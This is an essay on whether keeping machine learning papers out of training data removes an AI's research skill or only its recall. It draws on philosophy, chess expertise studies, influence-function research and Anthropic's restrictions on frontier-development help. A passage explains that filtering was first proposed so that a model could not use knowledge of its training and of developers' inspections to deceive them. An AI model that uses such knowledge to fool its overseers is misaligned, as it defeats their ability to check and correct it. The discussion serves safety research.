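# Does withholding machine learning literature limit an AI's research skill, or only what it can recall?

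## The proposal to withhold machine learning literature and the question it raises

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn from very large collections of text. These normally include machine learning papers, textbooks, technical posts and published code, which explain how to build and train such models. Some proposals for limiting AI self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, would leave this literature out of the training text, on the theory that a model that had never read about the technology behind it would be less able to advance it. How much less depends on what a model gains from the literature. It might gain mainly factual recall, the ability to state published results and methods from memory. Or it might also gain research skill, the ability to choose questions, form hypotheses, design, run and debug experiments,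 and interpret the results.

Suppose someone asks a model that was trained without any machine learning papers to speed up the code that trains a small language model. It could not recall published tricks, such as which low-precision number formats save time without spoiling the result. It could probably still program, so it could time each part of the code, rewrite the slowest part, check that the output was still correct, and repeat. How much faster could it make the training this way?

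Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs this task as a test, though on models presumably trained on the papers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the technical document released with them in June, gives the scores. Each score is the original training time divided by the fastest time the model achieved with all correctness tests passing, averaged over roughly 30 attempts. Claude Opus 4 made training 3.95 times as fast, and Mythos 5 made it 69.61 times as fast. Anthropic equates any speed-up above fourfold with four to eight hours of human work.

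We cannot tell from the scores alone how much of the gain came from remembered papers, but one comparison suggests that memory is not the only factor. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a speed-up of 32.64 times, compared with 50.67 times for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic looked at the transcripts and found that Opus 4.8 typically stopped after a single round of follow-up optimization and judged the result good enough, though its best attempts came close to the older model's best. The newer model's speed-up was about a third smaller, apparently because it was less persistent.

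### How a model acquires its abilities

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine what it produces. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A language model learns at this stage by predicting the next piece of text. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about the world but has not been specialized for any particular task.

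Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower set of examples, such as a large collection of radiological images for a model meant for radiology. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and the training process rewards good ones and penalizes bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so no human has to judge it. The speed-up test could serve as a training task of this kind, because correctness tests and a clock can score each attempt automatically. A model might get better at running experiments by practising on thousands of similar problems, without reading any papers.

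A model can also use information that it never learned during training. Users paste documents into the prompt, which is the text the model responds to, and many systems can search the web and read what they find. This doesn't change the model's weights, but it means that a model with no memory of a technique can apply it a minute after someone supplies the paper.

Deleting a machine learning paper from the pretraining text therefore blocks only one of the ways a model can learn what it contains. The model can still encounter the paper in fine-tuning data or search results, and scored practice may teach it some of the same knowledge without the text. Withholding, in the broad sense, means keeping chosen material out of a model's training by any method, and a strict version of the proposal would withhold research tasks as well as papers.

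Data filtering, one of the two main methods in the technical work, removes documents or single tokens (words or word fragments) on a chosen subject before or during pretraining. The model never learns from the removed text, though it may pick up related information from what remains.

Unlearning is further training meant to suppress knowledge that a model already has. The developer trains the model until it no longer shows what it learned from the material.

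In practice, it matters whether a subject is withheld during pretraining or removed afterward. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) note in *DETER* that a little fine-tuning can rapidly undo unlearning, whereas filtering the pretraining text holds up better. With medicine as the withheld subject, they find that actively suppressing it during pretraining holds up better still.

Filtering has become more mainstream in safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists work on pretraining data as a potentially powerful way to control what models can do, and describes the experiments as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. This partly explains why there is little evidence on any one subject.

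### Taking the papers out

The idea of filtering machine learning research out of training data goes back at least to May 2023, when its purpose was to prevent models from deceiving their developers, not to slow AI research. The reasoning was that a model with its own goals could fool its developers only if it knew a good deal about its situation, including that it was a model in training, how the training worked, something about its architecture, and how people inspect models for signs of trouble. Machine learning papers contain much of this information. The crude version of the proposal drops all machine learning papers on arXiv, a public repository of research papers, from the pretraining data, along with the main online forums about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). The proponent allowed that a finer selection might work better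 but preferred to remove too much, since some documents would slip through anyway. The proponent guessed that the machine learning papers on arXiv and two forums held about 80 percent of the relevant material.

The change of purpose since then, from preventing deception to limiting self-improvement, matters a good deal. Removing recall could be most of what is needed against deception, because a model that cannot remember how its developers test it is less able to beat the tests, even if it is good at running experiments. Self-improvement is different because human developers already have the published techniques and can use them themselves or paste them into a prompt. A model would speed up AI development by finding techniques nobody has published, and recall is at most a starting point for that.

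The proponent raised several objections, two of which directly concern the papers. The first is that removing them might damage the model's general ability. There is some evidence that training on computer code improves general reasoning, and machine learning papers might have a similar effect because they are dense and carefully argued. The proponent expected little damage from losing the forum posts, which make up a very small part of a training corpus, but explicitly did not extend that confidence to the papers. The proponent thought developers should accept any loss of ability for the sake of safety. The second, related objection is that good text is running short. The proponent replied that developers already discard text for being pornographic or under copyright, reasons that have little to do with safety.

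If this objection is right, withholding the papers would take away some skill as well as recall, because a model whose general reasoning improves from training on them has learned more than their results. The less general ability a model loses without the papers, the more likely it is that they supplied mostly facts. A small loss would not prove this, since a model could lose a narrow research skill without any visible drop in its general scores.

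The other objection is that a very capable system might infer what is missing. The proponent granted that this may be true but replied that nobody yet knows, and that it seemed highly unlikely for the removal to have little or no effect. The proponent also argued that a measure that takes little effort and could help a lot is worth taking even if it works imperfectly. On this view, a system that had learned from most of the internet might be able to derive the missing knowledge, while one with only a little data, or irrelevant data, almost certainly could not. A model trained on the web minus its machine learning papers falls between those cases, since its data still includes mathematics, statistics and a vast amount of ordinary code.

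### Restricting help instead

A developer can also leave the knowledge in the model and limit what the model does with it. Anthropic did this when it released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) preserved the policy's original wording. Anthropic would make Claude less effective, without telling the user, on requests aimed at frontier model development, such as building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure or specialized AI chips. The methods it named were altering the prompt, steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity as it runs) and fine-tuning that changes only a small number of weights. Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

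The secrecy caused more trouble than the restriction. Critics told Fortune (2026) that a tool should either do what a user asks or say that it won't. Anthropic soon dropped the secrecy and issued an apology, which Willison quoted. According to the system card as revised on June 11, a classifier automatically checks each request for frontier development work. In the Claude apps, a flagged request goes to an older, less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time), and the user sees a notice. Programmers using Anthropic's developer interface get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they have arranged for another model to handle the request. Anthropic said the restriction was meant to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards.

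The restriction outlived the summer, though its listed examples have shifted a little. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page with information from September 2026, applies it to both Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The page describes a narrow set of tasks, among them distributed training infrastructure, chip design and kernel development for certain non-standard chips. (Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip.)

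None of this removes any knowledge. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplies to vetted partners with some of the safeguards lifted, so Fable has learned everything Mythos has about training language models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models confirms that the newer pair also share weights.

A restriction on help therefore limits only the people it is applied to. Jeremy Howard, whose comments Willison reproduced, objected that Anthropic was limiting outsiders while its own staff kept using its best model for frontier research. He thought that any laboratory serious about slowing self-improvement should do the reverse. Anthropic has since given an example of internal use. In a video for investors, which Willison transcribed, its co-founder Tom Brown said that Mythos got Claude running on AMD chips in three days with almost no human intervention, and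 that Claude ported or wrote nearly all of the kernels. Anthropic is selling shares, so it has reason to present this work favorably, but the work is close to the kind that its public models hand over to a weaker model. If Anthropic had withheld the relevant literature from training, its staff would have faced the same gap in the model as its customers, at least until someone supplied the missing documents.

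A newer measure does bind Anthropic, but it too restricts how a model is used and removes nothing from the model itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes speed limits on self-improvement as one of five principles for legislation. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.

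### Three possible answers

A developer could settle what withholding takes away by training two models in the same way, except that one never saw any machine learning literature, and giving both the speed-up task. Each model would attempt it unaided, and then again with a summary of the published techniques in the prompt. No published experiment appears to have done this, or to have measured research skill in any other way after withholding machine learning literature, so the evidence has to come from other subjects and from models that did read the papers. That evidence has to decide between three possible answers.

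Withholding might remove research skill. The model without the literature would then do badly even with the summary in front of it. It would choose poor experiments, misread noisy results, or fail to see why a promising change had made training unstable, because it had never learned how researchers in the field reason about such problems. Advocates who want to use withholding to slow self-improvement need this to be true. But the model would also be worse at useful work that requires the same skill, including research on making AI safe.

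Withholding the literature might instead limit only what the model can recall. It would at first waste time on ideas that had already been tested, but the summary would provide most of what it lacked, because the model would have learned programming, mathematics and careful experimentation from the rest of its training. Filtering the pretraining data would then offer very little protection in any system that can search the web, and advocates of the filter would also have to control what the model can look up.

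The remaining possibility is that withholding delays both. Delay here means the extra general training, data or time that a model needs to reach a given competence without the subject's own data. At any one moment, the deprived model would be less capable than the other, but a larger or longer-trained version of it would close the gap. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, reach this conclusion for skills they withheld from models of chess, Othello, molecular strings and text. They also found that models needed less data to regain a skill as they improved at everything else. Ranking legal chess moves is very different from designing an experiment, so the result may not carry over to research. If it does, the value of withholding depends on how long the delay lasts compared with the pace of general progress, and a filter that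 held back one generation of models might have little effect on the next.

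## What separates knowing results from being able to do research

A model shows factual recall if it can correctly state a published result or method without documents or tools. It shows research skill if it makes progress on problems whose answers were in neither its training data nor its prompt. The two are hard to separate because most real work draws on both.

### A training run that goes wrong

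Suppose a developer is training a language model and watching its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text. The loss should fall quickly at first and then more slowly. In this run, it falls to 2.5 over the first 40,000 steps, then jumps to 6 within 50 steps. (The figures are invented, but sudden rises like this are a common problem in large runs.) The developer asks an AI assistant for help.

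If a developer asks how to fix a sudden jump in loss during training, an assistant that has read the machine learning literature can list common remedies from memory. One is to return to a copy of the weights saved before the jump, skip the batches of text that came just before it, and resume training. Another is to lower the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. A third is to clip the gradients, which are estimates, made at each step, of how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Clipping limits their size so that no single step can do much damage. The developer can try any of these within minutes, and the run may well recover without anyone learning what caused the jump.

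An assistant that has never read about sudden jumps in training loss can still investigate one. It could start by rerunning the same batches from the same saved weights. If the loss doesn't jump again, a passing hardware fault is a plausible cause. If it does, the assistant can try new batches from those weights, and then the old batches from weights saved much earlier. A jump in the first of these runs would point to the weights, and a jump in the second would point to the text. If the loss jumps in neither, the problem probably requires that particular text and those particular weights together.

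The assistant could also check the code that computes the gradients. It would measure the loss with one weight raised by a tiny amount ε, measure it again with that weight lowered by ε from its original value, and divide the difference by 2ε. The result should nearly match the gradient the code computes for that weight, and a clear mismatch suggests a bug. Finally, it could halve the learning rate, change nothing else, and repeat the comparison with several different random starting conditions, because a single stable run might be luck.

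This procedure might take days and a lot of computing. But it would also work on a fault nobody has written about, and a system meant to improve on the published state of the art will encounter many of those.

### Which parts depend on reading

Reading the literature seems to matter a great deal for some of the abilities in this example and very little for others. Nobody appears to have measured them separately, so the estimates here are based on what the work involves.

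Recalling results depends almost entirely on the literature. An assistant that has never seen the advice about skipping batches can't remember it, though it may work it out independently. Knowledge of results is also the easiest part to restore, since a page of notes in the prompt would cover the standard remedies.

Concepts and vocabulary are harder to restore. An assistant without the concept of a learning rate won't think to lower it or know what to search for. But much of the vocabulary comes from older subjects. Gradients come from calculus, and step sizes come from numerical optimization. The terms specific to machine learning would be missing, and a glossary might define them without making the assistant fluent in using them.

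Implementation here means writing the code that saves weights, replays batches and logs gradients, which is mostly ordinary programming. But the literature includes published code, so a thorough filter would remove many of the examples of how people use the standard training libraries, and an assistant might lose some practical competence as well as knowledge of the papers.

Experimental design is probably the research skill that depends least on machine learning literature. An assistant can learn from medicine, agriculture or psychology to change one thing at a time, keep a comparison group and repeat measurements. Some of the knowledge is specific to machine learning, such as how much two identical training runs differ by chance, or whether a result from a small model will hold in a large one. An assistant can measure chance variation by repeating a run. Testing a result at larger scale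 takes much more compute, so the literature saves a lot of work there.

Debugging combines a general method with knowledge of common causes. Any good programmer might think of replaying the failure, but an engineer who has seen many jumps in loss will start with the most likely cause. Papers may contain less of this knowledge than one would expect, because they mostly describe the version that worked. Technical posts and bug reports describe more failures, so a developer who filtered out only papers might leave most of the debugging knowledge in the training data.

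A model can draw on its reading in any subject to form hypotheses. One that knew numerical analysis could guess that rounding errors had built up in the weights, even if it had never read that this happens in language models. A model that also knew the machine learning literature would have more hypotheses to consider and would know which ones other people had ruled out.

Judging which ideas are promising seems to depend on experience of the field more than any other ability except recall. In the example, someone has to decide whether to investigate the jump or reload the weights and move on. Deciding well requires having seen the outcomes of many such cases, which a short summary is unlikely to convey. However, the published cases are a skewed sample, because researchers seldom publish failed ideas. An assistant could gather its own cases by doing many training runs.

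### Knowing how and knowing that

Philosophers have argued over a version of this distinction since the 1940s. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Gilbert Ryle (1945) denied that knowing how to do something amounts to knowing facts. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorizes them and can recite them all, but he might still play badly because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it.

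Ryle's main argument is a regress. If acting intelligently always required a person to consider a relevant truth first, such as a maxim, then considering that truth well would require considering another, because considering is itself something people do well or badly. A chess player, for example, would first have to consider which maxims suit which positions, and before that another truth, and so could never begin. Ryle concluded that at some point a person must simply be able to act well, without a further fact to explain the ability.

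For Ryle, a scientist is primarily someone who knows how to settle certain kinds of question, and only secondarily someone who has found out a lot of facts. He thought people learn to make discoveries through exercises in discovery. He also distinguished "museum possession" of knowledge from "workshop possession", because a person may know a great deal and be unable to use any of it on a new problem.

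If Ryle is right, withholding the literature might limit which results an assistant knows without limiting its ability to do research. An assistant could be good at finding the cause of a jump in loss without knowing any of the published remedies, and having read everything would not guarantee that skill.

Language models complicate this distinction. Ryle held that people learn methods through exercises, corrected by criticism and inspired by examples. Pretraining resembles such an exercise more than it resembles listening to a lecture, because the model constantly makes predictions and is corrected. A model trained to predict the text of thousands of accounts of experiments may have picked up some of the experimenters' reasoning as well as their results. But it has practiced writing papers, and only experiments on training data can show how much of that practice carries over to running experiments.

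In *Knowing How*, Stanley and Williamson (2001) rejected Ryle's distinction and argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Their argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* presents it, starts from grammar. Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper if she knows a fact that answers the question "Where can she find one?" "Mary knows how to swim" appears to have the same structure, so it should mean that she knows a fact that answers the question "How could she swim?" She would know of a particular way of swimming that it is a way for her to swim.

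The obvious objection is that a person can know this and still be unable to swim. An instructor might point at a swimmer and truthfully tell a beginner that he could swim that way too. Stanley and Williamson reply that the beginner knows the fact in the wrong form. To know how to swim, he must know it under what they call a practical mode of presentation, which means roughly that he thinks of the method in the way that guides his own movements. Critics suspect that this phrase is just another name for knowing how, and Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that it can't solve the problem. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make the idea clearer by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps the machine can already carry out.

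Defenders of Stanley and Williamson also answer the regress by saying that people can use a fact without deliberately considering it. Someone leaving a room turns the doorknob because she knows it opens the door, but she doesn't need to stop and think about that.

Their view does not seem to imply that withholding papers would remove research skill, even if the skill consists of facts and the papers contain them. Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, holds that people can't always learn a fact by reading a book, because description alone doesn't give a reader every way of thinking about a thing. A paper could describe exactly how to trace a jump in loss and still leave an assistant in the position of the beginner at the poolside. In 2017, Stanley and Williamson came to treat skill as a disposition to gain knowledge, partly to explain how skilled people cope with situations they have never met. On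 that account, an assistant could lack every stored remedy and still be skilled if it tended to find out what a particular run needed.

Both camps can accept that reading everything doesn't make a good researcher. The case for withholding literature depends on whether a model that has read nothing in the field can be a good researcher, which neither camp has settled. Ryle thought a cook might be excellent without ever considering a general rule about cooking, but this is only an illustration, and research may require more explicit knowledge than cooking does.

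### The case that skill is stored knowledge

Research on human experts offers the strongest reason to doubt that skill could survive without knowledge of the field. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested a master, a good amateur (Class A in the American ranking) and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. The positions came from real games between advanced players, except for some with the pieces placed on random squares.

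The master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt on positions from the middle of a game, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, while the amateur placed eight and the beginner four. The advantage disappeared on the random boards, where all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions, so the master didn't simply have a better memory.

Chase and Simon explained the difference by chunks, familiar groups of pieces that a player remembers as single units. They treated pieces that a player put down less than two seconds apart as belonging to one chunk. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were chains of pawns, the standard defensive arrangement around a castled king, or clusters of pieces of the same color. They also cited the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do but think of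 better ones. On this account, much of what looks like superior reasoning is the recognition of familiar groups of pieces.

Three players are a very small sample, and the test measured memory for positions, not quality of play. Simon later revised part of the result. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) reported that stronger players do have an advantage on random boards. This makes the contrast less sharp, but the explanation mostly holds, since a player who has stored more patterns will also find more accidental matches in a random arrangement. In *Templates in Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon (1996) tested players on up to five boards and found that experts recalled more pieces than the original theory predicted, so chunks of a few pieces can't fully explain their recall.

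An additional test in the 1973 experiment used nine positions from a book of chess puzzles. The master recognized four of them, each within a second. He placed 83 percent of the pieces correctly on those four and 79 percent on the rest. His general stock of patterns helped him a great deal, and knowing the particular position added little. Similarly, a machine learning researcher might forget every paper on unstable training but still recognize a run that is about to fail. A test of factual recall would miss this knowledge, even though it may well have come from those papers.

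The educational psychologists Tricot and Sweller (2014) go further, arguing that everything useful students learn through instruction is specific to a domain and that teaching general thinking skills is a mistake. *Why students should not be taught general critical-thinking skills*, a London School of Economics blog post, quotes reviewers who examined more than 130 papers and knew of no evidence that practicing cognitive skills without subject matter brings broad improvement. If experimental design and debugging are general skills of this sort, a model can't learn them in the abstract and then apply them to training runs.

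That inference goes further than the evidence. The review covered practice without subject matter, whereas a model deprived of machine learning papers would still have read about experiments on specific subjects in physics, medicine and software. The finding also doesn't establish how wide a domain is. Tracing the cause of a jump in loss may belong to the same domain as tracing a fault in any large numerical program. *generic thinking skills* (2022), a post on a personal blog, makes the commonsense point that someone facing a new subject should do better with systematic experiments than with random trial and error. It also cites research by Kate Bielaczyc and others on teaching people to explain material to themselves. The post is a weak source for the claim that general strategies can transfer, but the claim isn't eccentric.

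The comparison with people is also limited because language models didn't evolve their cognitive skills. In *Working Memory, Long-term Memory, and Instructional Design*, Sweller argues that people evolved to acquire generic cognitive skills without being taught, so teaching can add only knowledge of particular domains. A language model gets whatever general ability it has from training, so this reason for expecting instruction to add nothing general doesn't apply to it.

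The argument from expertise to withholding runs as follows:

1. Skill in a field consists largely of stored patterns specific to that field.
2. The field's literature supplies those patterns.
3. Therefore, withholding the literature removes much of the skill.

The chess experiments support the opening premise fairly well, at least for chess. Judgment about which ideas are promising and knowledge of the common causes of bugs also look like stored patterns, but experimental design looks less like one. A reasonable version of the premise would therefore cover only some parts of research.

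The claim that literature supplies the patterns is weaker, and the conclusion holds only if nothing else supplies them. Chase and Simon credited the master's perception to years of constant practice. Chess players also study published games, and the experiment could not separate what the master had learned by playing from what he had learned from books. A model could also practice by making thousands of small training runs as scored tasks. It would see thousands of loss curves and might learn which signs come before a jump without reading about them.

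Practice is limited in machine learning because a large training run can take weeks and cost millions of dollars, whereas a chess game ends within hours with a clear result. A model can practice far more easily on small runs, but some faults may appear only in large ones. The literature and developers' private records might be the only affordable way to learn about those faults. If developers withheld the training tasks as well as the literature, the model would have only the patterns it could apply from related subjects.

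The argument supports only a narrower claim, that withholding the literature removes the patterns that neither practice nor the rest of the training text provides. Experiments are needed to find out how many such patterns there are.

### Telling lost recall from lost skill

Comparing a model trained on the literature with one that wasn't can separate recall from skill only if the answers to the test problems are unpublished. Otherwise the first model can score higher by recalling the answers. An experimenter could plant faults in training code, such as a gradient that is wrong in one layer and only under certain conditions, and score each model on whether it finds the cause of the resulting jump in loss.

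Suppose the model with the literature finds 80 percent of the planted faults unaided and the model without it finds 50 percent, a gap of 30 points. Both then look for comparable new faults with notes on the published techniques in the prompt. If they now find 82 and 78 percent, the gap has shrunk to 4 points, and the model without the literature mostly lacked recall. If they find 82 and 54 percent, a gap of 28 points remains, and that model mostly lacked something the notes can't supply.

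The notes must not contain the answers, and they should come in two versions, one with only results and methods and one that adds worked examples of diagnosis. If the plain version closes the gap, the deprived model was missing facts. If only the worked examples close it, the model was missing patterns like a chess master's but could learn them from examples in its prompt. A gap that remains with both versions is the best evidence of lost skill, though unfamiliar vocabulary could still explain some of it.

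The experimenter would also need a third model, trained with an equal amount of equally dense text removed on an unrelated subject, such as astrophysics. If that model did just as badly on the planted faults, the cause would be the loss of difficult technical prose in general. A closed-book quiz on published results should confirm that the filter worked, since a model that still knows the standard remedies must have kept much of what the filter was meant to remove.

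A single overall score would hide most of what matters, so the experimenter should record how many runs each model used before it isolated the cause, whether it changed one thing at a time, and whether it repeated results that might be due to chance. The record should also include how much work each model did before stopping, because Anthropic's comparison of two Claude models on its speed-up task suggests that a model can score much lower just by stopping early. To test judgment separately, the experimenter should show each model pairs of untried ideas and have it predict which will work better. Both models should then get the same amount of practice on scored tasks, to see whether the one denied the papers catches up without reading them.

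## Which training data give a model its research skill

Until someone runs that comparison, some of the evidence comes from researchers who have traced particular answers from trained models back to the training documents behind them. If a model learned its facts and methods from different documents, a developer might be able to remove one and keep the other. If it learned its methods from documents of all kinds, withholding machine learning literature would mostly remove facts.

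### How to estimate what one document contributed

Researchers can measure exactly how much a document contributed to an answer by removing it from the training data, retraining the model, and seeing how much less likely the answer becomes. Retraining takes far too much compute to repeat for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate that change from the finished model.

The calculation compares two gradients, ∇f and ∇L. Here f is the log probability that the model assigns to a particular answer, and L is the model's loss on one training document. Training on that document moves the weights in a direction that lowers L. If the same movement raises f, the document supports the answer.

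The weights can't all move freely, because the model also has to predict its other documents. The Hessian, H, is a table of how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Where the curve is steep, extra emphasis on one document barely moves the weights. Dividing by the curvature accounts for this:

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

In a toy model with a single weight, suppose that raising the weight by one unit would raise f by 2 and lower the document's loss by 0.5. If the curvature is 4, the influence is −2 × ¼ × (−0.5), or 0.25. The influence is positive, so emphasizing the document makes the answer more likely. With a curvature of 1, the influence would be four times as large.

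For a model with seven billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers approximate it, often by treating the model's layers as independent. They then score and rank the documents. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with language models.

### Where facts and procedures come from

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They scored five million documents sampled from the pretraining text against 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The factual questions were about things like the height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and simple linear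 equations.

For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 percent of the factual questions but 7.4 percent of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30 percent and zero. A document that influenced a model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to the others, whereas each factual question mostly had its own set of influential documents. Documents explaining how to calculate a slope, in code or equations, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one.

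One would expect this if the models had learned a procedure from many examples and applied it to new numbers. Ruis and colleagues also tried similar-looking control questions that needed no reasoning, and mostly found no such overlap. They could only search a sample of the training data, so they may have missed rare but very important documents. They thought this unlikely for such simple mathematics, partly because many answers to the individual steps were in the sample and ranked low.

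The documents with the most influence on reasoning came mainly from mathematics, code, the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and arXiv. The researchers counted arXiv as one source, whatever the field, so this result doesn't show whether machine learning papers in particular were influential. StackExchange and code were also overrepresented among the documents that made the models' answers less likely, so an influential source isn't always helpful.

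*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) reports a similar result using a different method. It compares the probabilities that the Pythia language models assign to their outputs with how often related phrases occur together in the training text. As the models got larger, their probabilities followed those frequencies more closely only in factual question answering. In translation and mathematical reasoning, the larger models produced more novel text.

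Later work makes this contrast less clear. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked influence functions against actual retraining by training small GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical construction. On average, influence functions pointed toward the relevant sentences, but they were weak on facts. With the method that Sindlinger and colleagues found most consistent, 66 percent of the top-ranked sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two places. A model's recall of facts therefore also seems to draw on a good deal of indirect evidence.

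The retraining is better evidence about withholding because it doesn't depend on the estimates. The model trained on Wikipedia had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its data supported reasonably well. The researchers then removed every sentence that mentioned both halves of a learned fact, and sentences that mentioned only one half if that half was fairly rare. The retrained model missed 261 of the 660 but still got about 60 percent right. The test was multiple choice, so some of its correct answers were probably educated guesses. Even so, a model might be able to guess many of the machine learning results that a filter was meant to withhold.

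Grammar depended more on direct examples. At the two largest data sizes, removing a construction from the training data lowered accuracy on it to chance or below for three of the four constructions tested. A grammatical rule is more like a skill than a fact, but a model can still need to see sentences that use it. Some research skills may be like this. If only machine learning literature teaches how to read a loss curve, withholding that literature might remove the ability even though general debugging skill survives.

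General abilities, such as good experimental design, are much harder to trace to particular documents than a skill like calculating a slope. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) notes that general abilities may arise from so many different examples that there is no natural subset of the data to remove. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", adds that a model can learn reasoning skills from particular documents and then apply them far beyond those documents. General abilities are also hard to measure because, as *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out, a benchmark samples only one facet of a capability.

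### Facts and reasoning inside the weights

A model might also store facts and reasoning differently, wherever it learned them. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* by removing parts of a model's weights. They split the weights of certain layers into components and ranked these by curvature, the quantity the Hessian records, averaged over many pieces of text. A component that many inputs rely on has high average curvature because changing it harms predictions on all of them, while a component that matters for only a few memorized passages has low average curvature.

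The researchers removed the low-curvature components from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with seven billion weights. The share of a set of memorized training passages that the model could complete word for word fell from 99.9 percent to 3.4 percent. The model kept 95 to 106 percent of its original scores on logical reasoning and 93 to 99 percent on factual questions that came with a source text. It kept 74 to 86 percent on factual questions without a source and 66 to 74 percent on arithmetic-heavy mathematics.

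One arithmetic problem shows how narrow the damage could be. The edited model had to find the total number of sheep in three cities. It reasoned exactly as the original had and correctly worked out 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. Its score on computer science questions, the part of the test closest to machine learning, barely changed, going from 26.1 to 26.3 percent. However, the original score was already low, and exam questions are a poor measure of research skill.

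Merullo and colleagues therefore give good evidence that a model can lose much of its recall and keep most of its reasoning. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) reports that further training a model on its own untargeted output also separated the two, improving capability while reducing verbatim recall. But both experiments changed models that had already learned from all their data. A machine learning paper might leave its results in narrowly used weights and also strengthen reasoning in widely shared ones. Editing out the narrowly used weights would then remove the results but keep the stronger reasoning, whereas withholding the paper from the start would prevent the model from gaining either.

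### Whether machine learning is more like medicine or mathematics

The balance between knowledge and reasoning also varies by subject. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) used GPT-4o to break models' written answers into steps. In medicine, it scored knowledge by checking the facts in each step against textbooks. It scored reasoning by how much each step reduced another model's uncertainty about the correct answer.

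On four of the five medical tests, accuracy was more closely related to knowledge than to reasoning. On PubMedQA, which asks questions about biomedical abstracts, the correlation was 0.897 with knowledge and 0.465 with reasoning. Being good at reasoning in other fields evidently didn't make up for whatever one model lacked in medicine. It had already trained on worked reasoning, mostly in mathematics and code, but after medical fine-tuning it averaged 38.07 percent, compared with 52.79 percent for an ordinary base model given the same fine-tuning.

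In mathematics, reinforcement learning raised average accuracy from 40.5 to 61.7 percent, while fine-tuning on worked solutions raised it to only 51.9 percent. The researchers took this as a sign that mathematics depends more on reasoning. That is plausible but not well established, because they never measured knowledge in mathematics and trained only Qwen models with seven billion weights.

Most facts in machine learning, as in medicine, are empirical. Nobody can derive from first principles which learning-rate schedule will suit a new model or which chemotherapy drugs damage hearing.

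A model with a computer can try forty changes to a small training run, starting afresh each time, which a doctor can't do with forty drugs and one patient. When experiments take little compute and a program can score them, as in Anthropic's speed-up task, the model loses little by guessing wrong and can soon find the mistake. This kind of research is closer to mathematics. Large runs are more like medicine because they are too expensive for trial and error, so withholding the literature should hurt most there.

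A model trained without machine learning literature might be held back more by missing procedures than by missing facts. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) compares giving a model definitions, formulas and theorems in its prompt with giving it plans, ways to break up a problem, and ways to check the result. Both improved performance, but the procedures helped more across tasks and model families. If the same is true of machine learning, a summary of published results would restore less research skill than a good guide to diagnosing failed runs.

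### What code and mathematics add

If a model doesn't learn research methods from machine learning papers, code and mathematics are the obvious other sources. Earlier studies found that adding code to pretraining data improved general reasoning. In one of them, the results were best when code made up about a quarter of the text.

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) disagree, at least about code on its own, in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained some models on a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and others on the same corpus with standalone programs replaced by more of the other data. The models trained with the programs were much better at programming but scored 14.38 percent lower on mathematics. Their scores were 47.16 percent lower on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, but almost the same on the grade-school problems of GSM8K.

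Because the total amount of text was fixed, this result means that the model learned less mathematics from the programs than from the text that replaced them, not that the programs made it worse at mathematics. Zhao and colleagues think the earlier studies counted both standalone programs and pages that mix code with explanation as code, and that the mixed pages produced the gains in reasoning. They kept the mixed pages in both sets of training data, so their experiment is stronger evidence that standalone programs don't improve reasoning than that mixed pages do.

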